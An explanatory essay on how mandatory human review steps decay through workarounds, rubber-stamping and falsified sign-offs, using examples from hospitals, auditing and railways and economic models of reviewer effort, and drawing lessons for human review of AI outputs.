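# Workarounds and rubber-stamping of mandatory review steps, and what they predict for human review of AI outputs

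## What a mandatory review step is, and three ways it stops working

A mandatory review step is a check that a rule requires a person to make before work can continue or a decision takes effect. Hospitals, accounting firms, railways and armed forces all use them. For example, a nurse confirms a patient's identity before giving a drug, an auditor signs each test before the firm issues its opinion, and an inspector certifies a stretch of track before trains run over it. The rule usually also requires a record of the check, such as a signature, tick, scan or button click, and people who weren't present normally see only that record.

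The most basic purpose of a review step is to catch errors. *Reducing error and influencing behaviour* (1999), a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes an accident at a chemical works that had no system for checking calculations. A chemist working out quantities for a batch reaction accidentally transposed some figures, so the reaction ran with 70% of the base it needed, and the explosion destroyed the plant.

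Review steps serve other purposes too. They deter carelessness, because people take more trouble over work they expect a colleague to read. They assign responsibility, since a signature identifies who vouched for the item if it later fails. They also reassure passengers, investors, courts and others who cannot inspect the item themselves. An approver who signs without reading catches nothing, but his signature still assigns responsibility and reassures outsiders. Even deterrence lasts until the people whose work he approves find out. Empty review steps can survive for years, probably in large part because they still provide much of what an organisation wants from them day to day.

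### Bypassed, waved through, or signed for and never done

A shop till will not issue a refund until a manager swipes a card. On a busy Saturday the manager hangs the card on a hook beside the till, and the cashiers swipe it themselves. This is a workaround, an informal way of getting the work done that skips or alters a required step. *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings* (Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, 2013), a review of 58 studies, also defines workarounds by their motive, which is to get round a real or perceived hindrance in order to reach a goal, or reach it more easily. Only 17 of the 58 studies defined the term.

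In rubber-stamping, the reviewer completes the review step without examining what is under review. For example, a team leader with sixty expense claims waiting on a Friday afternoon selects them all and clicks "approve". The record is accurate, because she has the authority to approve the claims and did approve them. But she would have approved an improper claim too, so her approval is no evidence that the claims are valid.

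In the third failure, the record is false. For example, a cleaner at a public toilet might initial all of the day's hourly cleaning boxes at eight in the morning. Maintenance and safety staff use the term "pencil-whipping" for signing a record of an inspection or maintenance task that was skipped or only partly done. A similar practice in auditing is called premature sign-off, in which an auditor signs a required audit step as complete without doing it or another step in its place.

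In real cases, these categories can overlap. The card on the hook also produces a false record, because the till logs a manager's approval for each refund. The distinction still matters to anyone trying to find the failure afterwards. Comparing the till log with the staff rota might expose the borrowed card, and a camera in the corridor would expose the cleaner. No similar check would expose the team leader, because she was at her desk, logged in under her own name, doing what the procedure described.

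### Compliance and fidelity

Compliance is whether people recorded or performed a step at all, and fidelity is whether they performed it as intended. *A conceptual framework for implementation fidelity* (Carroll, Patterson and colleagues, 2007) uses "fidelity" for the degree to which staff deliver a programme as its designers meant it. A signature or a tick shows only that somebody made a mark, not that anyone did the check or did it properly. A published compliance rate may refer to recorded steps or performed ones.

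These measures can differ widely for the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist, a set of checks that an operating team is supposed to go through together around an operation. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates*, a study of gynaecological surgery, found the form in the patient's chart in 93% of cases, which it counted as compliance, but every item was ticked in only 22%. Neither figure measures whether the team stopped and talked. In *A qualitative study comparing experiences of the surgical safety checklist in hospitals*, observers watched a nurse at a hospital with the pseudonym Mbile fill in the list during an operation, speaking quietly to one surgical resident and to nobody else, and then put it on top of a cupboard. The British hospitals in the same study had complete forms and read the checks aloud, but staff often carried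 on with other preparations during what should have been a moment of silence.

A review step can treat the absence of a report as confirmation that a task was done. The psychologist James Reason (2008), in *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, describes the loss of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized. The ship used negative reporting, so the master assumed that the crew had shut the doors unless someone told him otherwise. He would hear nothing whether the crew had shut the doors or forgotten to.

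### Detection rate and base rate

Two numbers describe what a reviewer achieves. The base rate is the share of items reaching the reviewer that contain an error. The detection rate is the share of those errors the reviewer catches.

Suppose 1,000 items arrive and 20 of them (2%) are faulty. A reviewer who catches half of the faulty items and rejects no sound ones lets 990 items through, about 1% of them faulty, so she has roughly halved the fault rate. Her colleague approves all 1,000 without opening them, and all 20 faulty items go through. Yet she has made the right decision on 99% of items and he has on 98%, so the share of correct decisions barely separates them. A count of completed reviews doesn't separate them at all, because each has completed 1,000.

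When faults are rare, most checks also seem unnecessary to the reviewer. On average, one item in fifty is faulty and she notices half of those, so she finds a fault in only one item in a hundred.

The organisation cannot work out the reviewer's detection rate from her catches alone. If she catches ten errors, there may have been 10, 20 or 100 to find, so her rate could be 100%, 50% or 10%. To estimate it, someone has to recheck a sample thoroughly or add errors on purpose, called seeded errors, and count how many she catches. If she finds 20 of 40 seeded errors, 50% is a fair estimate, provided that the seeded errors resemble the real ones and she cannot tell which ones are seeded.

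*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that generative models build and test, proposes regularly measuring human review with seeded faults. It also offers an easier warning sign, which is an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors. This sign is useful only in large samples. A reviewer with a 50% detection rate has less than a one-in-a-million chance of catching none of 20 independent errors. But in a batch of 50 items with a 2% base rate of errors, she has about a 60% chance of catching nothing, so a lack of overrides there is little evidence of poor review.

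"Override" can mean two nearly opposite acts. A clinician who goes ahead despite a drug alert overrides a checking system and so bypasses a check. That may be right, and *Workarounds Emerging From Electronic Health Record System Usage* mentions overriding an alert to get critical medication to a patient quickly. A caseworker who rejects a system's recommendation also overrides it, but here the override is evidence that review took place.

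A second reviewer helps only if they judge the work for themselves. In an independent double-check, the second person works without knowing the first one's answer; in a primed double-check, they already have it. Two independent reviewers who each catch half would bring the 20 errors down to 10 and then to 5, if their misses are unrelated. Misses are seldom entirely unrelated, because some errors are hard for everyone to catch. If the second person simply goes along with the first, 10 errors remain even though two people have signed off. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* applies independent checking to machine recommendations by asking the reviewer to record a judgement before seeing the recommendation.

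### Misconduct, or a sensible response to a bad process?

Managers and researchers often disagree about why staff skip review steps. In *Toward the modelling of safety violations in healthcare systems*, Ken Catchpole describes managers who see departures from protocol as poor practice or even negligence. He thinks these departures more often come from well-intentioned professionals trying to work efficiently in systems poorly suited to the work.

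The argument usually starts from a distinction in human factors, the study of how people, tasks and organisations fit together. HSE defines a human error as an action or decision that the person did not intend, and a violation as a deliberate deviation from a rule or procedure. Misreading a gauge is an error, and so is doing the wrong thing in the belief that it is right. HSE counts workarounds as violations, which it describes as usually well-meaning and rarely malicious. Pencil-whipping is also a violation. Rubber-stamping can be either: an approver who decides not to read the page commits a violation, while one who skims it distractedly and sincerely believes that he has checked it makes an error.

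HSE's 1999 guide then sorts violations by their circumstances. Routine violations have become the normal way of working in a group. Situational ones come from pressures of the job, such as too few staff or missing equipment. Exceptional ones are rare and happen when people improvise after something has gone wrong.

Breaking a rule is easiest to defend when nobody could have followed it. Reason gives the example of British Rail, which forbade shunters to stand between wagons while an engine pushed them together. Sometimes the coupling was too short to reach unless the buffers were compressed, which happened only for a moment as the wagons met, so the only immediate way to join the wagons was to stand between them. Shunters died doing this every year. Reason explains that rules get this way because, after each accident, the people who write them ban some action that contributed to it. The range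 of permitted actions keeps shrinking, while the range of actions the job needs may not. In a study of Dutch railways that HSE cites, 95% of the workforce thought that work could not finish on time if everyone followed all the rules, and 80% thought the rules were mainly about pinning blame.

Reason also reports a study of 182 operators of a North Sea platform that tested two explanations of rule-breaking. A model based on supervision and punishment accounted for 20% of the variance. A model based on four other factors (the person's expectation of breaking the rule, the opportunity to work another way, a feeling of competence, and the quality of planning) accounted for 64%. Adding punishment to the second model raised this only to 67%. Reason concludes that stricter policing would bring marginal gains. But asking people how likely they are to break a rule comes close to measuring rule-breaking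 itself, so some of the second model's advantage may come from that overlap rather than from anything a manager could change.

But many violations have no noble motive. Reason himself describes habitual rule-breakers who overrate their skill and feel invulnerable, and people who take shortcuts to save effort. Debono and colleagues found more studies that reported harmful effects of workarounds than beneficial ones, and no study that had measured a benefit to patient safety. They found one measured link to harm, between not checking a patient's identity and errors in giving intravenous drugs. Most of the studies proposed effects without measuring them. Following a procedure can also be dangerous. On the oil platform Piper Alpha in 1988, most of those who followed the emergency procedure and gathered in the accommodation area died, while divers who disregarded it and climbed down survived.

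Unlike most hindrances, a review step is a delay put there on purpose, which weakens the defence of working around it. *The Impact of Coworkers’ Safety Violations on an Individual Worker*, a study of construction crews, distinguishes blocks built into the work as controls from blocks that nobody planned, such as missing equipment. Staff who find a review step irritating have not shown that it is badly designed. Signing for a check that was not done is a separate problem. If staff admit to skipping an unworkable check, the organisation has a chance to repair it, and a false record takes away that chance, whatever the motive.

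### Why the question now arises for AI outputs

Many plans for using AI safely depend on a person checking what the system produces, and some laws now require it. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors are costly, calls human review "a load-bearing premise" of AI governance and argues that it becomes review in name only when there is persistently more material than reviewers can handle. AI makes documents easy to produce but gives reviewers little extra time. The paper cites an estimate that AI wrote the entire text of 21% of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. It also cites a finding that about one in twenty papers accepted at two other computing conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that AI had probably invented. All of these papers had passed peer review, although the figure does not show that reviewers checked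 references in the past.

The duty to check is also spreading to people who were never hired as reviewers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that chatbot providers advise users to check important answers, and that AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, stop to ask the user for approval. The person who wants the task finished then also has to inspect it. Another hazard is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself.

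*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, goes further and treats the whole arrangement as incoherent. If a general-purpose system does an officer's analysis, verifying the result means doing the analysis again, which is the work the system was supposed to save. This argument is too sweeping for outputs that are much easier to check than to make. For example, looking up whether a cited court judgment exists takes a minute. The argument seems right for a summary of a long case file, where the danger is that the summary leaves something out. An official who is unable to repeat the work may sign anyway. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), an analysis of human roles in AI systems, does not count this as meaningful oversight, though the official may still take the blame.

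Evidence about AI review is recent. Evidence about nurses, auditors and inspectors goes back decades, but it comes from very different kinds of study. Observers can see shortcuts that leave no trace, but they can watch only a few places, and people may behave better when watched. Machine records cover every shift but don't show whether someone scanned a patient's wristband or a spare sticker. Anonymous surveys can reveal acts that people hide, but they depend on memory and candour. Official inquiries can compel documents and testimony, but they usually begin after something has gone wrong, so they miss the reviews that worked. Experiments offer the most direct way to measure a detection rate, because researchers can plant errors and count how many are caught. However, participants usually know they are in a study and have no queue of real work waiting.

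## Models of why reviewers stop looking

Economists usually model a reviewer as weighing the effort of looking against the likely benefit. Sociologists and safety researchers give more weight to the organisation, including what it wants from the review step and what its staff have come to regard as normal. Both groups predict that review will often weaken, but they disagree about when it will and what would restore it.

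### Why a good proposer gets less scrutiny

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In the paper's model, a subordinate recommends a project and his superior has the right to overrule him. If she knows nothing about the projects, her best move is to approve his proposal, because a project she chose herself would probably be worse. He then has real authority, although she keeps formal authority.

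How often this happens depends on how hard she looks. The model uses five quantities:

- B is her gain when her own preferred project goes ahead.
- α (alpha) is the share of B she can expect from the subordinate's preferred project. It runs from just above 0 up to 1, and at 1 his choice is as good for her as her own.
- e is the probability that the subordinate finds out which projects are good. If he doesn't, he proposes nothing and she gains nothing from him.
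- E is the probability that she finds out for herself. She chooses E, so it measures her effort.
- g(E) is the cost of that effort to her. Each extra bit of effort costs more than the last.

With probability E she is informed and gets B. Otherwise she approves whatever he proposes, which is worth αeB to her on average. Her expected payoff is therefore

EB + (1 − E)αeB − g(E).

Looking a little harder makes the first term grow at the rate B and the second shrink at the rate αeB, so the net gain is (1 − αe)B. She adds effort until this gain equals the cost of the next bit of effort, which is the slope g′(E):

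(1 − αe)B = g′(E).

In the simplest version of the model, the subordinate's favourite project is either exactly what the superior wants or worthless to her, so q = αe is the probability that she gets the right result without looking. As q approaches 1, the left side of the equation shrinks towards zero and her effort shrinks with it. This can happen even if she is conscientious, because she correctly judges that there is little to find.

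For example, let g(E) = cE²/2, where c sets how burdensome effort is. The slope is cE, so E = (B/c)(1 − q). If B/c = 1, she catches a fraction 1 − q of the errors. Suppose 10,000 proposals arrive. At q = 0.80, 2,000 are wrong, she catches a fifth of them, and 1,600 errors get through. At q = 0.99, only 100 are wrong, she catches one, and 99 get through. Her detection rate falls from 20% to 1%, but far fewer errors get through.

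Better proposals do not always mean that fewer errors get through. The share of items that are wrong and get through is q(1 − q), which is highest when q is one half. A proposer who is right 10% of the time gets so much scrutiny that only 9% of items are wrong and get through, but if he improves until he is right half the time, the share rises to 25%. The formula also gives all errors equal weight, so if the 99 remaining errors are the serious ones, the improvement may be much smaller than the count suggests.

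The quadratic cost also implies that a first glance takes almost no effort, which is rarely true at work. In the example, review improves the superior's payoff by 2% of B when q is 0.80 and by only 0.005% of B when q is 0.99. If opening the file carries a fixed cost of 0.1% of B, she still reviews the weaker proposer's work but never opens the stronger one's. B is also her own stake, which may be much smaller than the organisation's. With a tenth of the stake, she catches 2% of the weaker proposer's errors instead of 20%.

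Aghion and Tirole extend the model to a superior with several subordinates. With m subordinates, the condition becomes (1 − αe)B = g′(mE), and in the quadratic example her detection rate for each is divided by m. In that example, if she has five subordinates who are each right 80% of the time, she catches 4% of each one's errors. She may also concentrate on a few subordinates and ignore the rest.

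Deadlines have a similar effect. Suppose a new product will sell for 20 months, every month of investigation is a month of lost sales, and the superior would initially discover the truth at a rate of 10% a month. Ignoring interest, she signs at once if α/(1 − α) is at least 0.1 × 20 = 2, which means α is at least two thirds. If the product would sell for 90 months, she signs at once only if α is at least 0.9.

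Two features of the model limit how well it applies to other review steps. First, the superior approves blindly because an unexamined proposal is never worse for her than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole note that if one of the projects would do damage, and the subordinate can prove which one, she can get some protection without investigating by refusing to sign until he rules it out. Second, weak review has a benefit in their model, because the subordinate works harder at finding good projects when she is less likely to overrule him. They conclude that a firm does best to give a superior more subordinates than she can supervise closely. This reasoning fits a division manager looking for new projects much better than a nurse drawing up a dose.

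*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a worker who can do a task himself or hand it to an AI system and choose how hard to check the result. The benefit of checking is the chance that the AI is wrong, times the chance that the check finds the error, times the value of redoing the task. Raising the AI's accuracy from 65% to 95% therefore cuts the benefit of the same check to a seventh. Because even the first minute of checking takes effort, the worker's best choice can be not to check at all.

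In this model, a better AI can also lead to worse work. In an example using Huang and colleagues' illustrative figures, a worker is right 75% of the time alone, and a correct result is worth 14 points more to him than a wrong one. He is very poor at checking, and doing the task himself takes effort worth 2 points. If the AI is right 60% of the time, he would lose 0.15 × 14 = 2.1 points by handing over the task and save only 2, so he does it himself. If the AI improves to 65%, he would lose only 1.4 points, so he accepts its output unchecked, and the share of correct work falls from 75% to 65%. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) similarly concludes that people may rationally defer to an AI that is less accurate than they are, even with perfect information, because overriding it takes effort. It proposes a bonus for deciding independently.

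These models have more theory than data behind them. Huang and colleagues fitted their model to one clinician, whose readings they scored as correct only if they matched the experts on all 14 conditions. Of 38 cases, the clinician got 17 right alone, the AI got 14, and the clinician using the AI got 15, in about a third less time than alone. On the model's assumptions, the clinician caught roughly 9% of the AI's errors. Huang and colleagues offer this as an illustration rather than a test, and the clinician's two scores differ by only two cases. In a separate experiment, recruiters put in less effort when they had a better AI, as the effort models predict.

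### The inspection game

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate wants his project approved but has no forbidden act to hide. They contrast him with a taxpayer who cheats or a manager who embezzles. In those cases, everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong, and closer checking improves behaviour. Game theorists model such cases as an inspection game, in which each side adapts to the other. *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (Tsebelis, 1989) popularised the example of drivers choosing whether to speed and police choosing whether to enforce the limit.

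*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) uses a version with four quantities. A violator gains g and pays a penalty p > g if the inspector looks. An inspection costs the inspector k, and catching a violation earns the inspector a reward r > k. Each cell below lists the payoff of the person under inspection first, then the inspector's.

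| | Inspect | Do not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Violate** | g − p, r − k | g, 0 |
| **Comply** | 0, −k | 0, 0 |

If the inspector always looks, nobody violates the rules, so looking is wasted effort. If the inspector stops looking, people have a reason to violate the rules, which makes looking worthwhile again. The only stable outcome is a mixture in which the inspector looks, and the other side violates, just often enough to leave each other indifferent between their two choices.

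Let x be the violation rate and y the inspection rate. Inspecting yields the inspector xr − k on average and not inspecting yields 0, so the inspector is indifferent when x = k/r. Violating yields a potential violator g − yp on average and complying yields 0, so the potential violator is indifferent when y = g/p.

The penalty appears only in the formula for the inspection rate. With the payoffs from Rauhut and Junker's experiment, g = 5, k = 5 and r = 10, a penalty of 6 gives an inspection rate of 83% and a violation rate of 50%. Raising the penalty to 25 lowers the inspection rate to 20% but leaves the violation rate at 50%. Tsebelis accepts that a heavier penalty may reduce violations in the short run, but the inspector then finds fewer violations and inspects less often, until violating is worthwhile again. He shows that rewarding people for obeying the rule also reduces enforcement and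 leaves the violation rate unchanged.

The same game applies between the reviewer and her manager. The reviewer saves effort by signing unread, and the manager can spend effort rechecking her work. Doubling the penalty for rubber-stamping would then halve the rate of rechecking and leave the rate of rubber-stamping unchanged. To reduce rubber-stamping, the organisation would have to make rechecking easier for the manager or reward the manager more for catching an unread approval. In *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, Rauhut (2015) describes the general principle that when both sides try to outsmart each other, each side's incentives change only the other side's behaviour.

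Of the several objections to this surprising result, the most important for review steps concerns commitment. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses an inspector with a limited number of visits to spread over a longer period. If the inspector can commit to the equilibrium strategy, the other side obeys the rule for as long as visits remain. In the simple game above, with a penalty of 25, an inspector who reliably looks 21% of the time leaves violators worse off on average. With commitment, a heavier penalty helps, because the inspector can deter violations with fewer visits. But the inspector has to keep making visits that find nothing.

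A mandatory review step is an attempt at this kind of commitment, because it requires a check no matter how unlikely the reviewer is to find anything. Reviewers who rubber-stamp break the commitment by signing off without checking.

Rauhut and Junker tested the prediction on 196 people in a University of Leipzig laboratory. Participants earned money in a quiz, and then some could steal from each other while others could pay to inspect them. Each person played 15 rounds with the low penalty and then 15 with the high one, and a second experiment reversed the order. The higher penalty reduced inspection, though by less than the theory predicts. It also reduced theft, which in theory it should not affect. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters because people are not good enough strategists to reach the equilibrium. Another possible reason is that 15 rounds were too few for inspectors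 to finish adjusting, in which case the experiment measured the short-run effect that Tsebelis had already conceded.

Two other papers change the model itself. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, rebuilt the payoffs from empirical studies and found that severity may affect offending after all. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, replaced the perfect strategists with a limited number of people who copy anyone doing better. In simulations with 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, crime usually died out when penalties were either very heavy or barely larger than the gain from crime, and was most likely to take over at penalties in between. Heavy penalties worked because crime rates swing up and down in the model, and a large penalty brings the low point so close to zero that the last offenders can disappear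 by chance. Crime then never returns, because people only copy one another. That assumption fits workplace shortcuts poorly, since employees can think of them on their own.

Ishikawa and Fontanari's result for very scarce inspectors seems more relevant to review. In that case, the outcome depends on how common violations are at the start, not on the size of the penalty. If their initial frequency is below k/r, inspectors lose interest before violations spread, and violations tend to take over.

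The game also assumes that violations respond to inspection, and honest mistakes don't. Tsebelis contrasts the police with rain, which falls whether or not anyone carries an umbrella. A reviewer looking for honest mistakes faces something closer to rain. If mistakes occur at a fixed rate, she should check everything when that rate is above k/r and nothing when it is below, where k is the effort of one check and r is the value to her of catching a mistake. At a rate of 2%, checking is worthwhile only if catching a mistake is worth more to her than 50 times the effort of a check. The same applies to reviewing an AI system whose errors do not depend on whether anyone is checking.

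### Why a second check may add little

Organisations that doubt a reviewer often add another. Suppose each of two reviewers catches 90% of errors. Of 1,000 errors, the first misses 100. If the second works independently, she catches 90 of those and only 10 (1%) get through. Now suppose that nine times out of ten she accepts the first reviewer's answer without checking. She accepts 90 of the 100 missed errors, examines the other ten and catches nine, so 91 errors (9.1%) get through. An organisation that assumes independence will therefore underestimate its misses about ninefold. Primed double-checks in hospitals, where the second checker knows the first's answer, allow this kind of copying.

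The political scientist Scott Sagan argues in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, an article on guards at nuclear facilities, that adding security staff can increase the risks it is meant to reduce. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) lists his three reasons as common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation. A common-mode error is a single cause that defeats several safeguards at once, such as a wrong reference table that both checkers use. Shirking means each person does less because others share the job. Overcompensation means taking more risk because the extra protection feels reassuring.

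Ghaffarzadegan simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of the three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode error. The simulation shows that the mechanism can work, but not how often it does. Sagan accepts that his argument is a reason to think carefully about the number of guards and does not show that extra guards bring no net benefit.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, shirking can come from ordinary self-interest. Several owners share the profit from a project, and any of them can investigate it. Each owner gets only part of the benefit, and her effort is wasted if another owner also finds the answer. In the earlier example with q = 0.80, a single superior catches 20% of errors. If two owners each receive half the gain, each chooses an effort of about 9%, and together they catch about 17% of errors, slightly fewer than the single superior.

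This depends on what limits each reviewer's effort. Aghion and Tirole also consider the opposite case, in which each owner can reach a fixed level of effort without any burden but cannot exceed it. If that level is 10%, one reviewer catches 10% of errors and two catch 19%. A second reviewer should therefore help when the first is working at her limit, but may add little or nothing when the first could do more and has no reason to.

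Under the effort formula, a reviewer also has less reason to check items that a good colleague has already corrected. If the first reviewer removes 90% of the errors, the second faces a tenth of the original error rate, and her effort falls in roughly the same proportion if both have the same stake and find checking equally burdensome. An organisation could avoid this by hiding from her that anyone has already checked the items.

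### Ceremony, normalised faults and drift

Sagan also points out that after a disaster leaders have a political reason to add guards, because people inside and outside the organisation need to see them do something. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued more broadly in 1977 that organisations adopt many formal procedures because governments, professions and the public expect them, and conforming brings legitimacy and resources whether or not the procedures help with the work. When a procedure gets in the way, the organisation lets staff do the job as they think best while its records show the procedure being followed. Schools, for example, keep close track of teachers' qualifications and pupils' attendance but seldom inspect the teaching.

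Managers in such an organisation have a reason to avoid finding out whether review works, because measuring a reviewer's detection rate with seeded errors might produce a figure they would have to explain to a regulator. Meyer and Rowan's argument implies that empty review steps will last longest where outsiders demand a record of the check but cannot judge the result. It also implies that requiring more documentation will mostly add records without improving review.

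Diane Vaughan's 1996 study of the space shuttle *Challenger* describes a different failure, in which the reviewers did look. *Challenger* broke up in January 1986 after rubber seals in a joint of one of its booster rockets failed. Engineers had seen hot gas damage these seals on earlier flights, beginning in 1981, although the design allowed for no such damage. Each time, they analysed the problem, concluded that enough margin remained, and recorded it as an acceptable risk. The next review then started from that conclusion. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She found that the people involved had largely followed the review rules while their standard for an acceptable seal gradually loosened.

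A reviewer who has examined fifty reports with the same small fault, none of which led to harm, may read the fifty-first carefully and pass it, without anyone bypassing the check, falsifying it or signing the report unread.

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described in 1997 how a whole workplace can drift in this way without anyone deciding that it should. Managers press for lower costs and staff look for less tiring ways to work, and both pressures push practice towards the limit of what is safe. Nobody can see exactly where that limit lies. Rasmussen argued that several layers of protection can make the drift harder to notice, because removing one usually has no visible effect until the others fail too. He doubted that stricter enforcement would hold people back for long, and preferred to make the limit visible and teach people to cope near it.

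Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, argued in a 2009 book that individuals constantly trade off efficiency against thoroughness because they never have time to be fully thorough. They rely on rules of thumb, such as assuming something that normally works needs no check, or that somebody else will check it later. Most work gets done on time because of these shortcuts, but they occasionally cause accidents. Investigators who look only at the accidents are likely to treat an everyday habit as exceptional.

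### Observations that would separate the explanations

Hollnagel's account is close to the economists' effort model, and both predict hurried review when the queue is long. They differ on how people respond to rewards. In Aghion and Tirole's formula, a larger stake always increases effort, though perhaps only slightly when the reviewer is near her limit. If Hollnagel is right that time is the constraint, paying reviewers for errors caught will achieve little unless they also get more time for each item. An organisation could test this by offering some reviewers a bonus and others a shorter queue, then comparing how many seeded errors each group finds. An experiment on auditors' pay comes close to the bonus half of this test.

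Vaughan's account of normalisation differs more sharply from the incentive models. Incentive models explain missed errors by low effort, so they predict that reviewers who spend more time on an item will catch more errors. If reviewers spend a long time on an item, mention the fault in their notes and approve it anyway, low effort is a poor explanation. Another test is to give the same file to a qualified outsider. Normalisation predicts that the outsider will object to a fault that the insiders accept. The insiders should also reread the file outside their usual queue, because an outsider who knows about the test will probably try harder than reviewers do in their ordinary work.

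Drift is harder to separate from rational effort. Rasmussen's account predicts that checking will slowly decline even if errors, pay and workload stay the same. But a rational reviewer who starts a job without knowing the base rate would also relax gradually, as she saw one clean item after another and learned that errors were rare. The two models should differ in what happens when she learns that the supplier's error rate has risen fivefold. The effort model predicts that she will soon look harder, whereas under drift she may go on as before because the shortcut has become the team's normal way of working.

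The two economic models also disagree about what happens after an organisation raises the penalty for careless submissions, although both predict less checking. In the effort model, submitters take more care, so reviewers have less to find and check less. Fewer errors then get through if submissions were already right more than half the time. In the inspection game, the drop in checking eventually cancels the effect of the higher penalty, and violations return to their old level. To tell these outcomes apart, the organisation must measure the error rate by rechecking a sample some months after the change, because the number of errors that reviewers report will fall either way.

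Meyer and Rowan's argument is the hardest of these to test from inside an organisation, because it predicts that managers will not want the test. Comparing organisations is easier. Suppose two firms carry out the same required check, but one pays for any error it misses and the other passes that cost on to customers who never trace it to the firm. If both face the same regulator, Meyer and Rowan would expect similar paperwork from them. The incentive models predict that the first firm will catch more errors and be more willing to find out how many it misses.

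## Watching nurses scan and double-check medicines

On a hospital medicine round, researchers can watch a nurse give each dose and compare what she did with the prescription afterwards. This helps them find out whether staff perform a required check, how they perform it, and whether it prevents errors. Researchers have looked closely at two such checks. In one, the nurse scans barcodes on the medicine and the patient. In the other, a second nurse checks the dose before the patient gets it.

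### How barcode scanning works

Barcode medication administration uses a computer to check a nurse's medicine and patient against the doctor's order. The order goes into the hospital's computer system, a pharmacist processes it, and it appears in the patient's electronic medication record. The medicine's package and the patient's wristband each have a barcode.

Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, list seven steps for giving medicines. The nurse scans her own badge, collects the medicines, checks the labels against the electronic record, scans each medicine, scans the wristband, gives the medicine and records that she gave it. These steps are meant to confirm the "five rights" (the right patient, drug, dose, route and time). If something doesn't match, the computer alerts the nurse, who can correct the mistake, or override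 the alert and enter a reason. She should also finish with one patient before starting on the next, because medicines for several patients can get mixed up (Lichtner and Dowding, *Mindful Workarounds in Bar Code Medication Administration*).

The nurse is usually the last person who could stop a medication error, and Koppel and colleagues describe errors at this stage as the least likely to be intercepted. But a scan cannot catch a mistaken order, because the computer treats the order as correct. It also reads only the label, so it cannot detect the wrong tablets in a correctly labelled package. Scanning also depends on each barcode being attached to the patient or medicine it identifies.

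### How nurses get round the scanner

Koppel and colleagues studied five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched and shadowed nurses, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings about the scanning system, took part in one hospital's formal analysis of how the process could fail, and read a month of override logs from four of the hospitals. They used several methods because staff tend to keep quiet about workarounds and no single method would reveal them all. They found 15 types of workaround, which they linked to 31 probable causes.

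One workaround was to scan a copy of the patient's wristband instead of the one the patient was wearing. The researchers found copies on doorjambs, carts, clipboards and nurses' belt rings, and some nurses wore several on a sleeve. Scanning a copy can show that the medicine matches the patient named on it, but can't confirm that this patient is the person in the bed. If the nurse then goes to the wrong bed, the record still shows a match.

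Some of the causes were mundane. Some patients chewed, soaked or removed their wristbands, and others never received one. Many computers were on carts that were too big for patients' rooms or had to stay in the corridor to be plugged in. A nurse who took the scanner into the room and left the cart outside couldn't see a warning on its screen that she had the wrong patient. Batteries failed, so staff kept the machines charging continually, which made the batteries fail sooner.

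The barcodes on medicines also caused problems. Some were torn, smudged or crinkled, and others were covered by a label reminding staff to scan the barcode. Sometimes the pharmacy sent two 20 mg tablets when the computer would accept only the barcode of a single 40 mg tablet. A nurse with several packages for one dose might scan the same package repeatedly, so the computer never checked the others, which could contain a different strength or a lookalike drug.

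Other nurses trusted the scanner too much. They took a medicine from the drawer and scanned it without reading the label, expecting the alarm to sound if the medicine was wrong. This is a form of automation bias, and it removes the one check that would still work if the scanner failed.

The logs covered 307,698 medicine administrations in December 2005. Nurses overrode the system, recording a dose without a confirming scan, for 10.3% of medicines and 4.2% of patient identifications. For more than half of the patient overrides, they cited a missing or unreadable wristband. For about three quarters of the medicine overrides, they recorded only that the barcode would not scan, which could mean either a broken scanner or a nurse in a hurry.

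These percentages do not measure how often nurses worked around the system, because a copied wristband scans normally and is never logged as an override, while a nurse whose medicine has no barcode may have to override. The logs also show a benefit from scanning. In one later year at the same four hospitals, 23,828 alerts apparently led nurses to change what they were doing, for example by switching to the correct medicine. That is nearly four for every 1,000 scans of a medicine or patient. Nurses recorded roughly twenty overrides in the earlier period for each of these alerts. A nurse who sees that pattern could reasonably assume that a failed scan usually means a bad barcode.

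### Workarounds and errors in four Dutch hospitals

Koppel and colleagues listed the errors each workaround could cause but did not measure whether those errors happened. Van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues measured medication errors in four Dutch hospitals for *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (2018). Observers accompanied nurses who gave 5,793 doses to 1,230 patients. The nurses knew they were being watched but not exactly what the observers were recording.

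Doses given with a workaround had about three times the odds of an error as doses given without one (adjusted odds ratio 3.06). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and "adjusted" means the analysis tried to allow for other differences between the doses.

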